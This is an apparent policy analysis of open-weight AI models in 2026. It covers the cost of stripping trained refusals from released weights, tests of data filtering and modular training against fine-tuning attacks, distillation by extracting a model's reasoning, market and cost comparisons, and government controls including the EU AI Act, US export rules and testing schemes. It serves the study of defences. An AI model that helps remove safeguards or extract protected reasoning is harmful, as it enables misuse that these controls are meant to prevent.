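Z.AI said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200. Companies that host the model can still screen requests, but they didn't block Epoch AI's attacks either. Stricter hosts could stop some misuse by people who can't run such a large model themselves.

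A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon:

1. A program checked every document for words on a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents passed and needed no further check.
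2. In the strict version, the researchers removed all the remaining documents. In the milder version, for the last stage of training, a small language model read them and allowed the harmless ones back in.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning, the models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers can consistently undo older types of safeguards, which developers add after the main training, within several hundred steps.

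Ten thousand steps sounds like more of an obstacle than it is. By the rule of six operations per weight for each token,

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

which a single H100 chip could do in about seven hours. For a model as large as GLM-5, sixteen chips would need about two days. The cost of computing would therefore deter few attackers, though they would also have to collect the text and know how to use it.

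The models were also small and weak. Even the unfiltered one got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful material helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with search.

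Filtering training data is harder to apply to hacking because the skill overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test and its new model would score 90%. If removing material about cyberattacks from the new model's training data lowers its score to 80%, the removal cancels only a sixth of the improvement. Attackers still get a far better tool than before, even though defenders have lost some useful ability.

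Modular training might let a developer keep dangerous knowledge for trusted users while leaving it out of the published weights. During training, the developer directs what the model learns from hazardous documents into a separate group of weights, then deletes those weights from the public version. Shilov and colleagues tested such a method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using biology articles from Wikipedia. It worked better than ordinary filtering when some documents were mislabeled. Reversing it also took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as reversing a method that removes knowledge after training. However, the models were small, and knowledge of hacking would probably be hard to separate from knowledge of programming here too.

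### What would settle the disagreement

The best evidence on hacking would come from comparing organisations that install security fixes quickly with similar ones that install them slowly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public since 4 November 2026. If open models are giving attackers a large advantage, successful attacks on recently fixed flaws should rise much faster among the slow organisations during 2027, and investigators should find open models on the attackers' machines. If losses stay near their earlier trend in both groups, Lambert's original view will look right. If attacks rise mainly because attackers are using closed models, keeping weights private would have prevented little of the increase.

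Counting recorded flaws wouldn't show whether open release helps attackers or defenders more. If the count doubled in a year, that might only mean defenders were searching harder. The share of flaws exploited could also mislead, because if it stayed at 1% while the count doubled, attackers would be exploiting twice as many flaws.

Waiting for biological attacks to measure a model's risk would be unacceptable, so researchers need controlled trials. They could ask beginners to complete a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. One group would use only the internet, a second would also use an existing open-weight model, and a third would instead use the new model with its refusals removed. The difference in success rates between the second and third groups would measure the new model's marginal risk. If 10% of the second group succeeded, researchers would need about 200 people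 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 20%. A smaller trial that found no difference would be weak evidence that the weights were safe to publish.

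## Whether open models spread economic power

Nvidia claims in its open letter that open weights encourage competition and let start-ups build on advanced models without training their own. Open models have made AI much cheaper for many buyers, and they now process most of the text on some services. But companies with closed models still collect most of the money, and they pay much of it to the owners of chips and data centres. A few Chinese companies also make most of the open models people use.

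### Four things "prevail" can mean

Open models could prevail by being the most capable, the most used or the highest-earning, or by becoming the standard that others build on. In late 2026, closed models lead on capability and revenue, while open models lead on some measures of use and as a base for other models.

Mozilla found that closed models held the top four places in Artificial Analysis's capability index on 1 September, and open models held the next four. The best open models trail by some months, but not every buyer needs the best. A lab automating its research does, while an insurer sorting claims can choose on price once a model is good enough.

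The best figures on use come from routing services such as OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of its tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, their share passed 70% in October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Open-weight models' shares of spending are much lower. The table combines OpenRouter's figures with earlier ones from MIT Sloan. Its Vercel figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

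| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% |

These services are a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models in 2025, and it attracts customers who like to switch between models. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from Anthropic, and models that companies run on their own machines. Including the first two would raise the closed share, and including the third would raise the open share.

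Token counts are also a poor measure of work. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so its requests are long. On OpenRouter in October, the average agent request was 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of model responses. One company moving a wasteful agent to a cheap open model can therefore change open models' share of tokens more than thousands of people asking questions.

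Downloads are even harder to interpret. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, and that models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads ever made from Hugging Face. Those models are far too small to compete with Claude or GPT. A download also doesn't show that anyone used the model, and a testing program that fetches the same file every night adds 365 downloads a year.

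### Revenue and the standard others build on

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed an annual rate of $100 billion in July. If Anthropic accounted for about $60 billion of that, OpenAI accounted for about $40 billion. Customers still pay the most for work where quality matters. On OpenRouter, writing software to a specification accounts for a larger share of spending than any other task. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that money, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026) in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*.

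Revenue understates how much open models benefit their users. If a company replaces a $1 million closed service with an equally useful open one for $100,000, the company saves $900,000 and AI revenue falls by the same amount. Open models' share of spending is low partly because they are cheap. Still, revenue pays for the next training run, so it affects who will lead in two years.

In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that it matters most which models become the standard, because the models that developers build on will become the infrastructure of the world's AI. Both handle law and policy at a16z, Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Alibaba's Qwen is the closest to such a standard. Fortune (2026) reports that, by Alibaba's count, developers have made more than 300,000 models from it.

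But a standard can lose its place quickly. Meta's Llama was the usual choice for research two years ago. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that, among papers using several model families, the share using Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's share reached 62.1%. Switching is harder for businesses. Lambert observes that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough.

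Businesses have adopted open models more slowly than the token figures suggest. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in June about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open model in production, meaning in a product or process they relied on. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its survey of developers found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, even though 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones. Only 17% complained that models performed too poorly. More mentioned computing costs, security, maintenance and difficulty of deployment.

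### What the same work costs

A model's price per token can mislead because some models use far more tokens than others to finish a task. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares list prices with the cost of running each model through the same set of tests.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the tests |
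|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2 / $6 | $640 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less because its outputs are longer. K3 was also the slowest of the six models. The cheapest model in the table is closed, so a buyer who only wants a low price doesn't necessarily need open weights.

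Now suppose an insurer wants a model to read claims files. Each file takes 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output. Every file is new, so the insurer gets no discount for sending the same text twice. At these list prices,

Opus 4.8: 0.1 × $5 + 0.01 × $25 = $0.75 a file

GLM-5.2 from a hosting company: 0.1 × $1.40 + 0.01 × $4.40 ≈ $0.184 a file

The insurer would also spend more staff time testing and monitoring the hosted open model, say $6,000 a month. To run GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, the insurer could buy sixteen H100 chips, enough to hold a model the size of GLM-5. At the 2025 price of $500,000, spread over four years, the chips cost about $10,400 a month. Power and space add $3,600 and engineers add $36,000, for a total of $50,000 a month. Suppose the chips can handle up to 400,000 files a month.

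| Files a month | Closed | Hosted open | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | **$3,750** | $6,920 | $50,000 |
| 50,000 | $37,500 | **$15,200** | $50,000 |
| 300,000 | $225,000 | $61,200 | **$50,000** |

The closed model is cheapest up to about 10,600 files a month, the hosted open model from there to about 239,000, and the insurer's own hardware above that. The second threshold depends heavily on the staff costs and hardware capacity, which are assumptions. If sixteen chips could handle only 200,000 files a month, the insurer would need a second set, and owning hardware would not save money until about 315,000 files. All these models also have successors, so a real buyer would have to redo the calculation with new prices.

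Mistakes can outweigh these savings. Suppose GLM-5.2 gets three more files wrong per hundred than Opus 4.8, and each error takes $20 of an employee's time to fix. That adds $0.60 a file, which is more than the hosted version of GLM-5.2 saves. Opus 4.8 would then be cheaper than the hosted version at every volume, and the insurer would need more than 333,000 files a month before running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware saved money. The cost of fixing errors is probably one reason customers send most of their tokens to open models but spend most of their money on closed ones.

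Open models have also pulled down average prices. The average price on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. According to OpenRouter's breakdown, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), reuse of stored input accounted for 33% of the fall, customers moving to cheaper open models for 28%, and new models with lower launch prices for only about 3%.

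Some of these prices may not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices are below the cost of running the models and that lenders are covering the difference. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. If hosting companies doubled the price of GLM-5.2, the insurer's own hardware would break even at about 120,000 files.

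### Who keeps the profits

When many companies can host the same model, none of them can charge much more than the cost of computing. OpenRouter had 131 hosting companies in 2026, up from 78 the year before. That competition helps customers, but every host still needs chips, and few companies make chips or own large data centres.

Suppose a customer pays $1 for a piece of work on a closed model, and the lab spends $0.50 of that on computing and keeps the rest. A host then offers an equally good open model for $0.30, of which $0.25 goes on computing. If the lower price leads the customer to order three times as much work, the owners of the chips receive $0.75 instead of $0.50, the host keeps $0.15, and the model's developer may get nothing. The figures are invented, but on OpenRouter spending did rise more than eightfold during 2026 while prices fell. (Better models must have caused much of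 that rise.)

Taboga reaches a similar conclusion from share prices. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors thought cheaper AI would need fewer chips. Demand for chips did not fall in the following eighteen months. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%. The biggest falls were at two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, Zhipu (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models, barely moved. Both companies have cloud services, apps and existing customers, so they can earn money even if anyone can copy their models.

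Other news moved the markets in both periods, including a war between the United States and Iran in July, so Taboga describes the pattern without claiming to prove its cause. Moonshot then had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it could not serve everyone who wanted K3. A developer can publish a popular model and still lack the chips to profit from it.

Closed companies depend on the same suppliers. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. According to Fortune's report on its filing, it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Open weights therefore did not create the concentration in chips and data centres, but they don't reduce it either. A government that wanted to spread economic power further would have to address chips and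 cloud services directly.

This also helps to explain which companies give models away. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of what it costs a developer, so developers must expect to gain later. Two of the American companies now publishing weights, Nvidia and Amazon, sell the chips or computing power that every model needs. Amazon also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can profit whether open or closed models prevail.

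### Start-ups and science

Downloading a model saves a start-up the cost of training one, but its competitors can download the same model. Impink and Langburd Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, found that start-ups aiming at broad markets raised about 30% more money if they adopted generative AI within six months of its release. They warn that the advantage may disappear as others adopt it. The founders who adopted early may already have been better at raising money. Customers might eventually gain the most, through cheaper products.

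OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Investors are still betting heavily on the leading closed labs, even though open models are available. This doesn't show that small firms are failing, since they can build products on open models with little capital.

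To measure how open weights affect start-ups, researchers would need to separate their effect from that of cheap AI in general. They could compare industries where an open model suddenly became good enough with similar industries where only closed models were good enough. If new firms appeared equally fast in both, low prices for closed services would be the main cause.

Scientists use the freedom that open weights give them to customise models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers, found that scientists overwhelmingly chose open models, and that they customised open models in 40% of cases and closed models in 18%. Dunivin's figure for the use of open models in 2026 is lower, at 44% of papers that used a single family of language models. One likely reason is that the earlier paper also counted image models. Neither result shows how much of the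 research would have happened without open weights, since some of the scientists would have paid for a closed model.

Bond yields are more indirect evidence. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds tended to rise after open models were released and fall after closed ones were. Yields often rise when investors expect faster growth, so investors may think open models will do more for the wider economy. But many other things move bond yields, and the author concedes that an unmeasured difference between the releases could explain the result.

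### Dependence on Chinese models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. They accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in a year (Hugging Face, 2026). On OpenRouter, seven of the ten most-used open-model developers are Chinese, and their models handled 83% of open-model tokens over the past year and 87% in the last eight weeks. DeepSeek's models alone handled 46%. Large companies use Chinese models too. The only open-weight providers named in Databricks' index of business use are Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

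Use of Chinese open models is more divided in science. Among 2026 papers that used one model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open one, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjusting for other differences. Western scientists therefore depend much less on Qwen than the overall figures suggest.

Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model the way Washington withdrew Claude Fable 5, so users depend on Chinese companies mainly for the next version. DeepSeek also can't raise prices freely, because other companies can host the same weights for less. Customers switch quickly too. In Vercel's figures, Google lost more than half of its share of personal-assistant tokens in one month, mostly to DeepSeek.

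Western companies have begun to offer alternatives. Mistral, in Paris, published the weights of a trillion-parameter model in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

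Publishing a model doesn't mean people will use it. Mistral's earlier models appear in only 0.8% of the single-family papers that Dunivin counted for 2026. But Ergo limits what users would lose if Chinese developers stopped publishing. If Ergo had been the best open model on 3 December, the lag would have been at most twelve weeks longer. The loss could be more serious for cheap, high-volume work. In the week to 22 November, two small DeepSeek models handled about 80 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, while the three American models in the top nine together handled about 19 trillion.

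## How far governments can control open models

A government can try to control an open model through the chips its developer needs, the training run, the publication of the weights, the companies that host the model, or the people and businesses that use it. Once the weights are published, the government needs power over everyone who has a copy instead of just the developer, and some of those people will live in countries that don't cooperate.

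Suppose a Chinese company trains a model called Lantern with 2 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Lantern is good at both office work and hacking. Within a day, an insurer in Ohio downloads it to read claims, a criminal in a country that never extradites hackers downloads it to attack hospitals, and a laboratory in Jakarta downloads it to build its own model.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

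The US government's most drastic step so far was against two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Customers got them back on 1 July.

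A similar order against Lantern's developer would come too late to stop the insurer, the criminal or the laboratory from using Lantern, because none of them needs the developer's servers.

Supporters of open weights cite the withdrawal as an example of the danger of relying on closed models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned Trump and a group of AI executives that an American power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt the AI companies as well as their European customers. It adds that the episode made Chinese open models more attractive to European businesses. The warning is fair, but it is a better argument for keeping a downloaded model in reserve than for using one all the time. A company could have relied on Claude for most of the year and used a weaker model for 19 days. A government could also use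 its power to cut off access to stop a closed model from helping with an attack.

### Chips and training

Chip controls can't take Lantern away from anyone, but they might delay or weaken its successor. Until recently the controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent time on them in another country. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that at least seven Chinese universities with military ties were seeking Nvidia's H200 chips through brokers and rentals.

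The Commerce Department tried to close this gap on 16 November. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule is meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using the chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). It could also slow the Jakarta laboratory's next model, if the laboratory rents from a data centre the rule covers. It would hardly affect the criminal, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

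Foreign governments cannot inspect Lantern's training run without China's consent. They can make distillation harder, but so far American companies have done most of that work themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defences Anthropic announced in October. The company stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning, built a system to detect bulk copying, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. By its own figures, this cut the amount of reasoning copiers could extract by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also warned that copiers would move to less protected services, so the defences will achieve much more if its competitors adopt them too.

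### Europe's rules on publication

The European Union has the most detailed rules on open models. Its AI Act applies to any company that makes a general-purpose model available there, including through a download. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the European market. Open-source models are exempt from some of the rules only if they fall below that limit.

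| Duty | Qualifying open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical records for regulators and for companies building on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

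To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights, its design and information about how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A company that publishes its weights but forbids some commercial uses could therefore lose the exemptions.

The limit based on computing power can miss strong models. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that it is under the limit. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its abilities, but someone has to notice and assess the model first.

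Lantern is over the limit, so its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the limit, or of learning that it will. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These penalties matter to a company that sells in Europe, but a developer that gives its weights away and has no European business could ignore them.

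It could also write "not for use in the EU" in Lantern's licence. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, another company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes over the legal duties of the model's provider. If the Ohio insurer sold a Lantern-based claims service in Germany, it could become responsible for the risks of a model it hadn't trained.

Most people who alter models avoid these duties, because they become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If they can't find out how much that was for a model with systemic risk, they can use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The billion-word fine-tuning of GLM-5 described earlier would take at most 4.5 × 10^21 operations, less than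 1/700 of that threshold. The rule spares ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork, but it also means that someone can remove Lantern's refusals and post the result without taking on a provider's duties under the Act.

Enforcement may be slow. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and critics have faulted the pace and funding of its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

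### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general requirement to test a model before publishing it. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Dean Ball thought even this was preparing the way for a licensing system.

The scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models. The administration finalised it in August but decided not to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, so outsiders know about the exclusion only from leaks. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that the exclusion would cover both American and Chinese open models, and attributes it partly to a campaign led by Nvidia.

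Oktenli defends the exclusion in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*. He argues that a downloaded file does nothing by itself, so testers should concentrate on agents that developers have connected to passwords, browsers and live networks. These connections do make a model more dangerous, but the criminal can connect Lantern to the same tools at home, where nobody will test it.

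A law requiring approval before publication might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably doesn't protect weights. They still classify limits on open release as a prior restraint, which means the government blocks publication before a court has found it unlawful. American courts are very reluctant to allow this. Congress could more easily regulate companies that sell or host a model than people who only publish one.

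### China's rules and reasons

Only Beijing could easily have stopped Lantern before publication. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would have to register before exporting any of them. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said the rules would ban the export of models trained on what China calls "core data" and restrict models trained on "important data", whatever their size (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). It said most AI technology would remain free to export, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission for open release.

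AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft AI export rules cover models deployed on overseas servers but not access through an API. Chinese officials, like American supporters of closed models, evidently think a company gives up much more when it releases the weights than when it sells API access. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, before public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, so the proposal had not stopped open release by then.

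Beijing has given little explanation of why it allows open release. The commerce ministry says its draft export controls are part of its routine management of technology trade and aren't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The likely reasons for allowing open release are commercial and diplomatic. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that developers around the world were turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. Free weights attract these users, and foreign hosting companies supply the chips to serve them, which helps because China is short of advanced chips. Open release also supports Xi Jinping's claim that China shares its technology while America restricts it. If these are the reasons, Beijing may become less willing to allow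 open release as Chinese models get better and more useful to foreign armies.

### Hosts and users

Most people who want to use a model as large as Lantern will pay a hosting company, because they don't have enough chips. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's computing capacity. American law could require hosts to filter requests, check who their customers are and report attacks.

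Such a law would work best on companies that run the model themselves and sell access to it, because they can see the requests. A company that rents out bare machines usually can't see what its customers run on them. The criminal could rent sixteen chips under a false name, use a host in another country, or wait for a smaller model that runs on a home computer. Rules for hosts would therefore stop careless or unskilled criminals more often than determined ones.

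Governments have the most power over their own purchases. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products, including other companies' services built with them, though private use remains legal. The department feared that the technology could track users and send sensitive data to China (Farrell, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

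The fear about data makes sense for DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to the company, but much less for downloaded weights on a server with no outside connection. Some EU agencies are therefore testing Chinese models on their own secure servers, though Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, stresses that the models still need testing and access controls. An isolated model could still write faulty code if someone had trained it to.

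Zhou describes two bills in Congress that would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on such models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to ban models from at least ten Chinese developers, along with "derivative models" made from them by fine-tuning, merging or distillation.

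Derivatives are hard to trace. A fine-tuned copy of Lantern would have weights very close to the original's, so an inspector with both files could spot the relationship. A model distilled from Lantern has its own weights, so an inspector would need the training records to prove where it came from. Udinmwen (2026) says in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies already face this problem with outside products built on DeepSeek. The Ohio insurer would face this problem only if it sold software or services to the government.

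### Comparing the proposals

The table shows whom existing and proposed rules would reach once Lantern is public.

| Rule | Ohio insurer | Criminal | Jakarta laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | No | Hardly | Might slow its next model |
| China's draft export rules | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Only if it does business in Europe | In theory | Only if it does business in Europe |
| Ban on US companies using Chinese models | Yes | No | Only if it sells to US companies |
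| Mandatory US tests | Yes, if failing a test bars US companies from using a model | No, but hospitals get a warning | Only if it releases models in the US |
| Safe harbour or public funding | Offers an American alternative | Offers another model to misuse | Offers an American alternative |

As of mid-October the administration had considered putting Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, but had not listed any. A ban on US companies using Chinese models would mostly affect law-abiding businesses. The insurer in the earlier example, which handles 50,000 files a month, would pay $22,300 more each month unless it found an American open model just as cheap and accurate. In return, the country would depend less on Chinese suppliers and run less risk of hidden faults. Those are good reasons to keep Chinese models out of power stations and weapons, but weak reasons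 to ban insurers from using them to sort claims.

Mandatory tests would do more for safety. In 2024 the NTIA, which advises the president on technology, recommended criteria for deciding which models to test before anyone publishes their weights. In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way proposes compulsory tests for any lab that releases a frontier model in the United States. The government could make an American developer wait for the result before releasing a model. It couldn't do this with Lantern's developer, but it could download the weights, test them within days and warn hospitals which attacks to expect. It could also forbid American hosts to offer a model that failed.

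OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing would let a developer release its model if the government missed the testing deadline, which the Institute for Security and Technology identifies as a weakness. The government could finish testing a closed model after its release and ask for changes, but it could not recall an open one. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from the House of Representatives, would instead require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors. An aide to one of its authors told Transformer that the final text would force companies to do what the auditors considered necessary. Transformer gave the bill little chance of passing, because House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. The bill's most disputed clause would override state laws on the development of AI models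 for three years.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he doubted that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar models. This is a strong objection to tests that apply only to American models, which would burden companies such as Amazon but not cover Lantern. It is weaker against tests that cover every model on the American market, because those would at least give defenders the same information about Lantern.

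In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests protecting labs from antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Labs want the protection so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other threats. Company lawyers often won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs, according to Just Security.

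This would give American companies a steadier supply of open models without forcing any lab to take part. But a lab that makes its money from closed models might be pleased if its open models failed the evaluation, because the lab would keep the legal protection without creating a free competitor. The government could withdraw the protection from a lab that repeatedly published nothing. A lab might also meet its obligations with a model too weak to draw users away from Chinese models, so the law would need to define "capable".

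Hedlin would rather the government paid for American open models directly. It would set standards for performance and safety and promise to pay any American lab, but only once the lab had published a model that met them. He also wants agencies to favour secure American open models where they suit the work, and he wants closed labs to sell open developers the right to distil their models.

He thinks the fund would need tens of billions of dollars. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and would earn its developer $2 billion after publication. A prize of just over $4 billion would make it worth publishing, so $30 billion would pay for seven such models. If a new one came out every four months, the money would last a little over two years. Some companies publish without a subsidy, including Amazon and Reflection AI, a start-up that Nvidia has backed with about $800 million, so the government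 could easily end up paying for models that would have been published anyway.

The best reason to spend the money is safety. If developers could collect the prize only for models whose safeguards survived determined attempts to remove them, it would pay for research that the market neglects. Hedlin also argues that China would be more willing to agree on safety standards for open models if America had frontier open models of its own that the standards would cover. Neither benefit would stop the criminal from using Lantern, even after better-protected models appear. The Jakarta laboratory could also improve Lantern and publish the result under Indonesian law, which neither Washington nor Beijing controls.
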